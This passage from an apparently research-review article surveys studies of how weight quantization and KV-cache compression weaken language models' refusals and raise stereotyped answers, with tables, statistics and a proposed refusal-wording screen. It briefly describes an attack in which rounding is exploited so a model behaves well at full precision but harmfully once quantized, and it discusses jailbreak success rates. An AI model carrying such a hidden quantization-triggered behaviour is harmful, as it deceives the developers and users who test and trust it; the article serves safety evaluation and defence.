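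This result is weaker than it sounds, because each correlation rests on fewer than ten formats. If quality and safety were unrelated, each model's sign would be like a coin toss. All six signs would agree in only about one pairing out of 32, so about 35 of the 36 pairings would split by chance. The split therefore doesn't show that the models behave in opposite ways, but it is evidence against a strong link shared by all six. A quality score would need such a link to replace a safety test.

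### A screen based on the wording of refusals

Full safety tests of every variant take time, so Kadadekar built a screen to pick out the variants that need them most. Safety-trained models tend to open their refusals with the same few words. The variants that refused less often also lost some of this habit. Their refusals became longer and began in more varied ways. The Refusal Template Stability Index (RTSI) turns this into a score:

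1. Collect the refusals that the reference model and the variant give to the same prompts.
2. Measure four features of each set: the share of refusals with the most common opening, the number of different openings relative to the number of refusals, how evenly the refusals are spread over those openings, and their average length.
3. Take the size of the change in each feature and rescale it so that the smallest change in the study counts as 0 and the largest as 1.
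4. Add up the four results, giving more weight to features that were more closely linked to lost refusals in the study.

A score below 0.10 means low risk, and 0.40 or more means high risk. For Llama-3.2-1B under GPTQ, the share of refusals with the most common opening fell by 33.5 percentage points and the average refusal grew by about 68 tokens, which gave a score of 0.43. Of the 45 variants, 23 were rated low risk, and all ten dangerous variants were among the other 22. The best single feature, the number of different openings, flagged nine of the ten when it also cleared 23 variants.

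Catching all ten dangerous variants is weaker evidence than it looks, because Kadadekar used the same 45 variants to set the scales, weights and limits, which made a good result likely. Kadadekar got the same result after leaving out each variant in turn and recalculating the weights and scales from the other 44. But the choice of features and the limits didn't change, and the other 44 still included the same model in other formats. Ten is also so few that, even if they were a random sample of all dangerous variants, the 95% confidence interval for the share caught would start at 72%.

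External validation would mean applying the screen unchanged to models that had no part in its design. Kadadekar looked for suitable public data and found none with the full text of refusals from several compressed copies of one model. A trial on data from two models that differed in size and later training, not in compression, exposed a weakness. Llama-2-7B had refused 79 of 100 harmful prompts and Vicuna-13B none. The formula returned a score of 0, the lowest possible risk, because it had no Vicuna refusals to analyse. Kadadekar treats this as missing data, but a developer who read only the score would approve a model that refused none of the harmful prompts. The screen also needs the variant's answers to harmful prompts, which limits the work it saves.

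### Other methods and sampling settings

Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025) compared quantization methods in *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability*. The project grew to 66 quantized variants, according to Ferrara (2026) in *QuantiBias*. Kharinaev and colleagues first tested Llama 3.1 8B, which had gone through safety training, and Mistral 7B, which they describe as unaligned. They took an existing set of safety questions, kept those that GPT-4o rated more likely than not to be refused, and removed poor ones by hand, which left 1,067. The table gives the share of answers that a judge model rated safe.

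| Variant | Bits | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 16 | 93.1% | 84.8% |
| AWQ | 4 | 89.5% | 83.1% |
| QUIK | 4 | 93.3% | 76.4% |
| QuIP# | 4 | 84.4% | 79.5% |
| AQLM | 2 | 89.0% | 77.9% |
| QuIP# | 2 | 84.3% | 70.1% |

QUIK, which leaves some important weights unrounded, was the safest 4-bit method for Llama and the least safe for Mistral. On Llama, AQLM at 2 bits was safer than QuIP# at 4 bits. A developer therefore can't rely on tests of another model to choose a safe method, or assume that using more bits is always safer.

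Five linguists checked part of this by hand, using answers from four versions of Llama. They rated 7.4% of the reference model's answers unsafe, compared with 7.8% for QUIK and 13.5% for 2-bit QuIP#. Another 6.3% of the QuIP# answers were gibberish or repeated text, which they counted separately as neither safe nor unsafe. The judge model's ratings matched the linguists' on 92% of answers.

The fourth version was a copy of Llama whose ability to refuse had been deliberately removed. The linguists rated 37% of its answers unsafe. Yet it scored 73.9% on SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test of knowledge about safety, the same as the original. A model can pick the safe answer from a list and still write an unsafe one, so multiple-choice tests are also a poor substitute for testing a model with harmful requests.

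Sampling temperature, like compression, can change when a developer deploys a model. It controls how often the model picks a token other than the highest-scoring one. At 0 the model always picks the highest-scoring token, and higher values make its answers more varied. Prasad and Pal (2026), in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, tested nine models at three precisions (16-bit, 8-bit GPTQ and 4-bit AWQ) and six temperatures from 0 to 1. They covered 161 of the 162 combinations and had six models judge about 322,000 answers.

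Compressing the models from 16 bits to 4 left the rate of successful attacks unchanged or lower for seven of the nine. The clear exception was SmolLM3-3B, which already had the weakest safeguards and whose rate rose from 18.5% to 36.0%. Higher temperatures changed the average rate only modestly but made individual decisions less stable. Among the vulnerable models, Prasad and Pal's measure of this instability reached 53.0% at a temperature of 1.

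Prasad and Pal found that the combined effect of quantization and a higher temperature on the rate of successful attacks was generally less than the sum of their separate effects. For example, if quantization alone raised the rate by 5 points and a higher temperature alone raised it by 3, both together would usually raise it by less than 8. Testing the two settings separately would therefore rarely have missed a much larger joint effect for these models, although a combination can still be worse than either change alone.

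### Stereotypes at lower precision

Rath and Maliakkal (2026), in *Quantization Undoes Alignment*, tested three models on 12,148 questions from BBQ, a test of social bias, asking each question five times at each of five precisions. Each question describes a situation involving people from different groups and asks something that the description doesn't settle, so the right answer is always "unknown". They then took the questions on which a 16-bit model had never chosen the stereotyped answer and counted how many drew that answer at least once after compression. They also measured perplexity, a standard quality score that rises when a model gets worse at predicting ordinary text.

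| Model | 8 bits | 6 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits | Rise in perplexity at 3 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.5% | 1.3% | 3.4% | 21.1% | 83.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.9% | 0.9% | 5.6% | 17.7% | 10.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.1% | 0.3% | 2.2% | 6.0% | 27.5% |

Ranking these models by their rise in perplexity would have put them in the wrong order. At 3 bits, Mistral's perplexity rose least, but Mistral developed new stereotypes on almost three times the share of questions that Qwen did. At 4 bits, perplexity rose by 2.8% to 10.5%, and Mistral again had the smallest rise and the most new stereotypes.

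Chance is an unlikely explanation for the changes at 3 bits, even though the models picked tokens partly at random. Across all the questions on which Phi had shown no stereotypes before compression, the stereotyped answer made up 19.5% of its replies afterward. Its answers changed on only 21.1% of those questions, so it must have chosen the stereotyped answer about nine times out of ten on the ones that changed. The same calculation gives similar figures for Mistral and Qwen.

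Compression also removed some stereotypes. On questions that the 16-bit models had almost always answered with a stereotype, the rate of stereotyped answers fell from 95.8% to 70.6% at 3 bits. But more questions changed for the worse, so the overall share of stereotyped answers rose from 17.5% to 24.2%. When changes in the two directions balance, the average does not show them. According to *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026), Hua and colleagues found that quantization altered bias on up to 21% of items while the overall scores stayed the same, a failure of agreement that a check of the margin would miss.

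Ferrara looked at free-form answers, mainly from Qwen3.6-27B, which has 27 billion parameters and is far larger than any of Kadadekar's models. On short tests, compression hardly affected its safeguards. It refused 97.9% of directly harmful requests at 16 bits and 97.7% at about 1 bit, and it chose the unbiased answer on ambiguous BBQ questions about 97% of the time at every precision. Its score on a general knowledge test fell from 94.7% to 87.7%. Quality was a misleading guide to refusal in the opposite way from Kadadekar's small models, because it dropped while refusal held steady.

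For the open-ended test, Ferrara used 320 requests that could elicit a stereotype without asking for one, in Arabic, Chinese, English, French, German, Japanese, Russian and Spanish. Two judge models, Qwen3-8B (a smaller relative of the model under test) and Claude Sonnet 5, scored the answers.

| Bits per weight | Stereotyped answers according to Qwen3-8B | According to Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
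| 5.24 | 4.2% | 23.8% |
| 2.79 | 5.3% | 26.7% |
| 1.13 | 7.8% | 26.6% |

In Claude's ratings, about one in four answers contained a stereotype, although the model that wrote them had passed the refusal and multiple-choice tests. The two judge models' ratings differ on whether compression made this worse. The rate nearly doubled in Qwen's ratings, while in Claude's it rose by 3 points and then levelled off. In a smaller comparison, Claude's ratings agreed well with those of a third judge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Qwen's were uncorrelated with both. Ferrara therefore calls the increase provisional.

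The table also has no result for the original 16-bit model, so readers can't tell how many of these stereotypes came from compression rather than from the original model. Ferrara's abstract still calls increased bias quantization's main side effect, which is a stronger claim than these results support. A second set of prompts provides better evidence that bias rises at very low precision. As precision fell from 5.24 to 2.79 bits, the share of biased text rose from 13.5% to 23.0% by Claude's count, and Qwen's count also rose. But in five smaller model families, the differences between 8-bit and 2-bit versions were within the margin of error.

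### Why the audits disagree

The audits disagree most about AWQ. Kadadekar rejected four of five AWQ variants, while Prasad and Pal found no increase in successful attacks for most of their models in the same format. They counted different things, which may explain part of the disagreement. For example, a reference model might refuse 90 of 100 harmful prompts and give harmful answers to 10. After compression, it might refuse 60, reply to 30 with confused text and still give 10 harmful answers. Its refusal rate would have fallen by 30 percentage points with no change in the number of successful attacks.

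The effects also varied by model, and small models may be more vulnerable. Kadadekar's largest losses occurred in Llama-3.2-1B and Phi-2, and Prasad and Pal's one clear failure was a model with 3 billion parameters, while Ferrara's 27-billion-parameter model kept refusing at about 1 bit. But size can't be the whole explanation, because Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B are about the same size and had very different results in Rath and Maliakkal's tests.

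The bit labels on compressed models can also understate their precision. Ferrara measured the size of each file and found that a "4-bit" version of Qwen averaged 5.24 bits per weight and a "2-bit" version 2.79, because some parts stayed at higher precision. Two audits that both report 4-bit results can therefore have tested quite different amounts of rounding.

The choice of prompts can hide a loss of safety. On the broad set of questions that Kharinaev and colleagues started from, AWQ lowered Llama's share of safe answers by 0.6 percentage points. On their harder selection, the share fell by 3.6 points. A compressed model will usually still refuse the requests that the original refused easily, so an audit with few borderline cases will tend to show little change.

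Whether compression appears to increase or reduce bias can depend on how bias is measured. *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that quantized models showed less preference for stereotyped sentences over their opposites when the test compared the sentences' probabilities, but tended to show more stereotyping when they had to answer questions. The probabilities of both kinds of sentence had fallen, which suggests that the models had become less certain rather than less biased.

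Random variation accounts for some of the remaining differences. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) examined how the random seed and temperature affect refusals at fixed precision. For Llama 3.1 8B, decisions flipped at a rate of 5.1% at temperature 0 and 23.6% at temperature 1. An audit that runs each prompt only once can mistake these changes for effects of compression.

The audits agree more on mild compression. Kadadekar found that judged refusal changed by less than 3 points for every GGUF format from Q4_K_M up, although one Q4_K_M variant failed another check. Rath and Maliakkal found new stereotypes on fewer than 1% of questions at 8 bits. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* reports that two measures of bias shifted by less than 0.3 points in a 4-bit copy, though this was a single run. *Stochastic Monkeys at Play* (2024) reports that 8-bit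 models stayed safe, while 4-bit weights tended to weaken safety.

Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto, however, found in *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* that quantization consistently reduced both fairness and safety. Their safety tests covered Korean and Arabic as well as English, whereas Kadadekar used only English prompts. For a developer, 8 bits is a sensible starting point, but an 8-bit copy that behaves like the original in English could still differ in other languages, so it needs testing.

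### What an audit can establish

An audit can show that a particular file, run with particular software and settings, behaves differently from the reference model. That difference is enough reason for a developer to prevent the selector from choosing the variant, whatever caused it.

Kadadekar looked inside the models for signs that would distinguish dangerous variants from harmless ones and found none that worked. Researchers can represent refusal as a direction in a model's internal activity, and this direction was almost unchanged in every AWQ and GPTQ variant, including those that had lost most of their refusals. Neurons associated with safety had 1.39 times as much rounding error as other neurons, but this was equally true of variants that still refused. Researchers have to vary rounding while holding everything else constant to find out whether it causes the loss of refusals.

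An audit also gives limited guidance on untested variants. GPTQ lowered the refusal rate of Llama-3.2-1B by 68 points and that of Mistral-7B by 12, so one model's result would have poorly predicted the other's. Predictions within one model are somewhat more reliable. In Rath and Maliakkal's tests, the number of new stereotypes never fell as bits were reduced, so a 5-bit version of Phi would probably lie between the 6-bit result of 1.3% and the 4-bit result of 3.4%. But results down to 4 bits would have given little reason to expect the 21.1% found at 3 bits.

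Egashira and colleagues showed in 2024 that an attacker can exploit rounding to create a model that behaves well at full precision but harmfully once quantized. A developer who compresses a downloaded model therefore has to test the compressed file, even if the original passed every check.

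## Experiments that separate rounding error from noise

If a 4-bit copy of a model refuses less often than the original, the cause could be the exact pattern of its rounding errors, or it could be that any change of that size to the model's weights would weaken refusal. The audits couldn't separate these explanations because they didn't compare the quantized copies with copies whose weights had been changed by the same amount in some other way. One 4-bit copy is a fair guide to the model's other 4-bit copies if any change of that size has the same effect, but if the pattern matters, the copies can behave differently and a developer has to test each one.

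Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, made this comparison with the small chat models Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B. Kaya pre-registered the study, writing down the main tests and decision rules before collecting the data for them. The record is in a private repository, so outsiders have to ask to see it.

### Two shifts in opposite directions

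Kaya tested each model in two settings. In the forced start, the model continues a cooperative reply to a harmful request after the opening has been written for it. In the free start, the model writes the whole reply to a jailbreak prompt, which disguises a request to get past safety training. A judge model classified each reply by whether it fulfilled the request. The table gives the paired shift in compliance from 16 bits to 4, in percentage points. A positive number means the 4-bit copy complied more often.

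| Setting | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced start (562 requests) | +6.2 | 0.0 | −1.6 |
| Free start (400 prompts) | −2.3 | −10.3 | +3.8 |

Only two of these shifts are statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Qwen2.5-3B continued harmful replies in 24.2% of cases instead of 18.0%. By Kaya's own labels, this increase was 19.4 points, with a 95% interval from 6.0 to 33.4. Llama complied with 34.8% of the jailbreak prompts instead of 45.0%.

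Llama's apparent improvement seems to come from reacting more strongly to jailbreak-style writing, not from recognizing harm better. The 4-bit copy also refused more harmless requests written in that style (15.2% instead of 9.5%), while its refusals of plainly worded safe requests hardly changed. This comparison used only 210 prompts and was not pre-registered.

When Kaya combined the jailbreak prompts with a forced opening, Llama's shift almost disappeared. A developer would have needed to test free replies to detect the change in Llama and forced openings to detect the one in Qwen2.5-3B.

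### Why changed answers alone prove little

Llama's free-start result shows how the paired test works. Of the 400 prompts, 54 got compliance only from the 16-bit model and 13 only from the 4-bit copy. The other 333 got the same label from both. The paired shift is

(13 − 54) / 400 = −0.1025, or about −10.3 percentage points.

The McNemar test uses only the 67 prompts whose label changed. If quantization had no overall effect, each would be equally likely to change in either direction. A split at least as uneven as 54 to 13 would then happen about once in two million tries.

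Label churn, the share of prompts whose label changes, was 16.8% here (67 of 400). In the forced-start test of the same model it was 18.5%, but 52 of the 104 changes went in each direction, so the net shift was zero. Judged by churn alone, quantization would have seemed to affect Llama about equally in both settings.

Kaya used 8-bit copies as a null comparison, in which the rate should stay the same, to find out how much churn to expect from a harmless change. The copies predicted ordinary text almost exactly as well as the originals, but only 7% to 35% of their forced-start replies matched the original token for token. Labels changed for 9.6% of prompts in Qwen2.5-3B, 10.1% in Llama and 3.0% in Qwen3-4B, while the rate shifted by +0.7, −1.2 and −1.2 points respectively, none of them significant. When two candidate tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny error can change which one is chosen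 early in a reply, and the rest of the reply then differs too.

Ordinary sampling causes even more disagreement between runs. When Kaya let Llama pick tokens partly at random, two runs of the same 16-bit model disagreed on 18.9% of prompts, compared with 19.4% for a 16-bit run and a 4-bit run.

Servers add some variation of their own. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (Blagojevich and Sunderland, 2026) studied two models that choose from a fixed list of options. Restarting a server with identical settings changed up to 22 of 2,400 decisions, and switching to different software at 16 bits changed up to 16. Quantizing to 4 bits changed between 84 and 139, well above the variation from servers. But across 31,275 questions, one 4-bit copy got 436 of the original's correct answers wrong and corrected 430 of its errors, so accuracy barely changed.

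*The Vulnerability Window* offers a simple formula for which decisions change. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) deals with reward models, which score answers and so choose between them. It treats rounding as random noise with a typical size σ. If the original model prefers one answer by a margin m, the chance that rounding reverses the choice is

P(flip) = Φ(−|m| / σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A margin equal to σ gives a 16% chance, and a margin of 2σ gives about 2%. In the 30 combinations of model and quantizer tested, 89% to 100% of flips had margins below 2σ. The formula worked less well for chat models used as judges. For one of them it predicted that 23.6% of decisions would flip, and 37.6% did.

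Noise of this kind can still change overall compliance if the model has more narrow refusals than narrow answers, or the reverse. Suppose a model narrowly refuses 60 prompts and narrowly answers 20, and noise flips a tenth of each group. Six refusals become answers and two answers become refusals, so the model answers four more prompts overall. Almost any noise of that size would raise this model's compliance. Alternatively, the rounding error itself may push most prompts in one direction, in which case a different error could push them in the other.

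For general text, compression resembles noise. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) examined 802 compressed or disturbed copies of 19 models. After Felicio adjusted for how far each copy's output probabilities had moved, most compression methods changed about as many token choices as random noise did. In close cases, they reduced the leading token's margin about as often as they increased it. These results concern the number of changed tokens, so they don't show whether a particular rounding error pushes refusal in one direction.

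### Copies with artificial errors

To answer that question, Kaya made 16-bit copies of Qwen2.5-3B and Llama and added altered versions of the 4-bit rounding error to their weights. The table shows these versions for the five made-up weights from the opening section and how much each changes the unit's sum when the inputs are 1, −1, 1, 0 and −1.

| Added error | Five example errors | Change in the sum |
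|---|---|---|
| Real | +0.03, −0.04, +0.05, 0, −0.03 | +0.15 |
| Shuffled | 0, +0.05, −0.03, +0.03, −0.04 | −0.04 |
| Gaussian | +0.01, −0.03, −0.02, +0.06, +0.03 | −0.01 |
| Mirrored | −0.03, +0.04, −0.05, 0, +0.03 | −0.15 |
| Half | +0.015, −0.02, +0.025, 0, −0.015 | +0.075 |
| Double | +0.06, −0.08, +0.10, 0, −0.06 | +0.30 |

Shuffling keeps the same errors but attaches them to different weights. If only the sizes of the errors matter, shuffled copies should shift like the real one. The Gaussian version replaces the errors with random numbers of the same overall size, which tests whether any noise of that size is enough to cause the shift. The mirrored version keeps the size and position of every error but reverses its sign. If any disturbance to those weights weakens refusal, the mirrored copy should shift in the same direction as the real one. The half and double versions test whether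 the shift grows with the error, as it should if the error causes it.

Kaya also added the unaltered error to a 16-bit copy. This copy uses no 4-bit arithmetic, so any shift must come from the changed weights.

| Added error | Qwen2.5-3B, forced start | Llama-3.2-3B, free start |
|---|---|---|
| Actual 4-bit copy | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Real error in a 16-bit copy | +4.8 | −10.7 |
| Shuffled, three versions | +2.7, −1.8, +0.9 | −7.3, −1.0, −6.0 |
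| Gaussian, three versions | +2.0, +1.1, −2.5 | +6.5, +0.3, +0.8 |
| Mirrored | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Half | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Double | +10.7 | −17.8 |

The six random versions average +0.4 points for Qwen2.5-3B and −1.1 for Llama, and neither average differs significantly from zero. This is strong evidence against the idea that any disturbance of this size would have had the same effect. The steady growth from half to double supports the same conclusion, as do the mirrored copies, though their support is weaker because neither of their shifts is significant on its own.

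For Llama, the real and mirrored results give a rough estimate of how much of the shift depends on the sign of the error. Half their difference, (−10.3 − 3.7)/2 = −7.0 points, reverses with the sign, while their average, (−10.3 + 3.7)/2 = −3.3 points, stays the same. So up to a third of the shift could be a general reaction to disturbing those weights. Llama's shuffled copies averaged −4.8 points, nearly half the real shift, which suggests that the exact position of each error may not explain the whole shift.

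Individual random copies also changed how often Llama complied. One Gaussian version raised the rate by 6.5 points, and one shuffled version lowered it by 7.3 points. The experiment therefore shows that the direction of a shift depends on the particular error, but six random versions are too few to show whether rounding is more dangerous than other errors of the same size. Khan, L and Misri (2026), in *Bits or permutations?*, had the same problem when they measured how strongly a small model favours one answer letter in multiple-choice tests. On their scale, 4-bit rounding raised this preference from 0.15 to 0.53. One random error of the same size left it at 0.15 and another raised it to 0.37, so they called the comparison inconclusive.

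*Aligned but Fragile* is harder to reconcile with an average effect near zero. It added Gaussian noise to the weights of Llama-3-8B, and every noise level raised the attack success rate, from 10.7% to between 14.7% and 16.7% on one measure. But the noise was not matched to a rounding error and was probably stronger than Kaya's. The mildest level raised perplexity by 26%, while Kaya's random errors raised Llama's by about 7% on different text. Strong noise may generally weaken refusal even if weaker noise can either weaken or strengthen it. The experiment also suggests that the pattern of the errors matters, because 4-bit weights raised perplexity by only 9% but attack success to 21.0%.

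Kaya's half-size error raised Llama's perplexity, a standard measure of quality, by only about 0.5%, yet the model's compliance with jailbreak prompts fell by 5.8 points. No real format produces exactly this copy, but a developer who relied on perplexity would probably have considered it identical to the original.

### Other formats with similar numbers of bits

Different quantization methods introduce different errors, so the same model should shift under some methods and not others. AWQ, GPTQ and Kaya's default format all use 4.50 bits per weight. MXFP4, which stores weights as very short floating-point numbers, uses slightly fewer, and Q4_K_M uses slightly more.

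| Format | Bits per weight | Qwen2.5-3B, forced start | Llama-3.2-3B, free start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 4.50 | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| AWQ | 4.50 | +4.8 | +1.0 |
| GPTQ | 4.50 | copy unusable | −5.2 |
| MXFP4 | 4.25 | −0.7 | −16.0 |
| Q4_K_M | 5.00 | −1.2 | +2.5 |

AWQ reproduced the shift in Qwen2.5-3B but not in Llama, while MXFP4 reproduced it only in Llama. Q4_K_M produced no significant shift in either model, although it changed 15.8% of Qwen2.5-3B's labels and 11.5% of Llama's. Q4_K_M's extra half bit doesn't explain the lack of a shift in Qwen2.5-3B, because a finer version of the default format also uses 5.00 bits and still shifted that model by +4.1 points.

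Perplexity doesn't predict these differences. MXFP4 worsened the prediction of ordinary text more than the default format did in all three models, yet it left Qwen2.5-3B's forced-start behaviour almost unchanged. Quantization methods are much more alike in their effects on general text prediction. *Why Do Some Inputs Break Low-Bit LLM Quantization?* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared 50 pairs of 3- and 4-bit methods and found that they tended to do badly on the same texts, with an average correlation of 0.82.

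Kaya's results help explain why the larger audits disagree, even about the same model. Kadadekar's AWQ copy of Llama-3.2-3B had a refusal rate 22.7 percentage points lower than the original's, while Kaya's AWQ copy showed no significant shift. The two studies used different prompts and software, so the rounding errors are only one possible reason for the difference.

### How far the result reaches

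Kaya tested only models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, so the size of these shifts may not carry over to larger models such as Ferrara's. Kaya also used greedy decoding (a temperature of 0), whereas deployed assistants usually sample. The McNemar result covers one run of each model on these prompts and provides little evidence of how often a shift would appear with other settings.

Kaya first noticed Llama's free-start shift in a development set of 200 prompts, where it was −14.5 points, and confirmed it on the 400 new prompts. Qwen3-4B's shift was +10.0 points in the development set but +3.8 on the new prompts, where it was no longer significant after correction. Without the new prompts, Kaya could have reported three shifts instead of two.

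The labels are another weak point. Kaya was the only human labeller and agreed with the judge model on 78% to 90% of forced-start replies, depending on the model. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was between 0.50 and 0.60. Most disagreements were over replies that reached the 128-token limit. Kaya often counted a reply as harmful once it had clearly begun to help, while the judge tended to count it only if it contained the harmful content itself.

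This partly explains why the human estimate for Qwen2.5-3B is so much larger than the judge's, but sampling also contributes. Kaya labelled all 101 pairs of replies on which the judge's labels differed, but only 50 of the other 461. In the largest group, each labelled pair represents about 16 prompts, so changing one label can move the estimate by nearly 3 points. The 101 pairs account for only 4.4 of the estimate's 19.4 points. The direction is better supported than the size, because Kaya found only the 4-bit reply harmful in 34 of those pairs and only the 16-bit reply harmful in nine.

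There are no human labels for Llama's free-start shift. Scores from a second judge model, Llama Guard 3, also dropped, by 7.2 points, so the result doesn't depend on one judge, though both judges were quantized.

### Probes inside the model

Testing would take much less work if a developer could predict a variant's behaviour from an internal measurement. Kaya tried this with the refusal direction, measuring how far each model's internal activity lay along it just before the reply began or continued.

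In Qwen2.5-3B, the real error moved the activity away from refusal by 0.80 units, and the mirrored error moved it slightly towards refusal. Both shifts fit the model's behaviour, but those in other copies don't. A Gaussian version moved the activity away from refusal by 0.66 and MXFP4 by 0.61, yet neither made the model significantly more compliant. In the free start, the 4-bit copy's activity moved even further, by 1.42, without a significant change in compliance. Across 15 copies, the correlation between the probe and the behaviour was not significant (−0.44). It was slightly stronger for Llama, at −0.54 across 14 copies, but the double-size error caused the largest drop in compliance even though it moved the activity away from refusal.

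Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues (2026), in *Silent Alarm*, developed a probe based on J-space, a set of internal signals that correspond to words the model could go on to produce. Their protocol has three steps:

1. Give the model 313 harmful prompts and 320 harmless ones that sound alarming, and stop before it writes anything.
2. In each layer, take the 100 words with the strongest signals and count those related to danger or refusal, such as "illegal" and "cannot".
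3. Calculate SafetyAUC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt has a higher total count than a randomly chosen harmless one. A score of 0.5 means that the counts don't separate the two groups, and 1 means that they separate them perfectly.

A second score, safety headroom, also counts words related to compliance, such as "sure" and "step". It falls if these words become more typical of harmful prompts. Prosvirnin and colleagues recommend holding back a compressed copy if either score clearly drops. They also compared the scores with the share of replies to harmful prompts that a separate grader rated harmful.

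| Model | Change in SafetyAUC at 4 bits | Change in headroom at 4 bits | Harmful replies, 16 bits → 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.000 | −0.013 | 2.2% → 2.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | −0.041 | −0.088 | 20.4% → 18.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | −0.004 | −0.052 | 4.8% → 4.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.006 | −0.044 | 6.7% → 5.4% |
| Qwen3-4B with extra safety training | +0.003 | 0.000 | 34.5% → 32.9% |
| Qwen3-4B with refusal removed | +0.086 | +0.073 | 90.4% → 87.5% |

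The probe can detect large differences between models. At 16 bits, the model with refusal removed had a SafetyAUC of 0.59, while the ordinary Qwen3-4B had 0.97. The model with extra safety training was an exception, scoring 0.98 but still giving many replies that the grader rated harmful. It had learned to offer alternatives instead of plain refusals, and the grader may have treated some of these as help with the original request.

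The probe was much less useful for predicting the effects of quantization. The three copies with the largest drops in headroom gave no more harmful replies than their originals. Prosvirnin and colleagues argue that a drop may reveal a weakness before the weakness affects replies. That is possible, but none of their 4-bit copies became more harmful by this measure, so we can't tell from their data whether a drop gives early warning of harmful replies.

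The protocol needs only one pass through the model per prompt and no written replies, so a developer could use it to decide which variants to test first. But a stable score would not be a good reason to skip testing a variant. At 8 bits, both scores for the model with extra safety training barely changed, while its share of harmful replies rose from 34.5% to 37.4%. That increase of nine replies could be due to chance, and a developer would have to test more replies to find out.

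## Experiments on compressing the attention cache

Storing the KV cache with fewer bits can change a model's behaviour without altering its weights, and it can save a lot of memory. In a hypothetical model with 32 layers, each of which stores a key and a value of 1,024 numbers per token, every token adds 65,536 numbers to the cache, or 131 kilobytes at 16 bits per number. A conversation of 100,000 tokens fills 13 gigabytes, and ten such conversations at once fill 131. At 4 bits, the ten would need about 33 gigabytes. The weights take up the same space however many people use the server, so when memory runs short, the cache is the easiest place for the operator to save it.

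A safety report that identifies the tested model only by the name or checksum of its weight file will also appear to cover the server with the 4-bit cache, even if nobody tested that variant.

*The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression* (2025) notes that any safety instructions in the cache are a natural target for compression, because servers keep them for a long time and reuse them for many requests. It also reports that compression weakens some instructions much more than others.

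### Refusals at lower cache precision

In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026) tested eleven models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters. They kept the weights at 16 bits and reduced only the cache, to between 8 and 2 bits. Of their 1,894 prompts, about 1,100 were harmful requests, jailbreaks or attempts to obtain private information. The others were harmless and tested whether the models refused too much or stopped following instructions. A judge model, WildGuard, labelled each reply to a harmful prompt as a refusal or compliance.

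Their main measure is the share of the original's refusals that become compliance:

ConditionalFlip = (prompts refused at 16 bits but answered after compression) / (prompts refused at 16 bits)

The table gives some of the results on AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests. Perplexity is relative to the same model with a 16-bit cache.

| Model | Cache bits | Perplexity | Refusal rate, before → after | ConditionalFlip |
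|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 4 | × 1.03 | 63.1% → 61.9% | 15.2% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 4 | × 1.03 | 91.9% → 88.5% | 5.4% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 3 | × 1.26 | 91.9% → 74.6% | 20.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 3 | × 1.5 | 99.0% → 98.3% | 0.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2 | × 335 | 99.0% → 8.1% | 91.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3 | × 4.8 | 93.1% → 96.3% | 1.7% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 3 | × 9.1 | 93.8% → 47.7% | 51.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4 | × 6,900 | 99.0% → 10.0% | 90.3% |

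Mistral-7B is Xu and colleagues' leading example of a silent failure, because it lost 15.2% of its refusals while its perplexity hardly moved. But ConditionalFlip counts changes in one direction only. The published rates imply the following numbers of prompts:

| | Refused at 4 bits | Answered at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Refused at 16 bits | 278 | 50 |
| Answered at 16 bits | 44 | 148 |

The compressed model answered 50 prompts that the original refused, and refused 44 that the original answered. If compression had no overall effect, a split at least this uneven would happen more than half the time. Mistral's result is therefore mostly label churn of the kind Kaya measured, and the change in its refusal rate would fall within a margin of 2 percentage points. But the compressed model fails the test of agreement, and someone who tried every prompt on both variants would get 242 answers, compared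 with 192 from the original alone.

Yi-1.5-9B is a better example of a loss that a perplexity check would miss. At 4 bits its perplexity rose as little as Mistral's, but its refusal rate fell by 3.4 points. At 3 bits its refusal rate fell by 17 points while its perplexity rose by 26%. Gemma's perplexity rose twice as much as Yi's at 3 bits, yet Gemma kept nearly all its refusals. An operator checking perplexity would have caught the most extreme failures in the table, since no operator would keep running a model whose perplexity had risen several hundredfold.

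Models also start to fail at different bit widths. Gemma lost 0.8% of its refusals with a 3-bit cache and 91.8% with a 2-bit cache. In a smaller test, Qwen2.5-7B lost 5 of 18 refusals at 6 bits. The much larger Qwen2.5-72B lost 0.2% at 4 bits and 98.4% at 2. Xu and colleagues conclude that no bit width is safe for every model. In their simulations, 8 bits came close, because no model's refusal rate on AdvBench changed by more than 0.6 percentage points.

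An 8-bit cache did worse in real serving software than in simulation, where it had lost only 0.2%. Xu and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-7B in vLLM, a common program for serving language models, and sent it 100 AdvBench prompts. With a 16-bit cache, the model refused 99. With an 8-bit cache in the e5m2 format, it refused 69, a ConditionalFlip of 30.3%. With another 8-bit format, e4m3, it refused 93, a ConditionalFlip of 7.1% (95% interval 3.5% to 13.9%).

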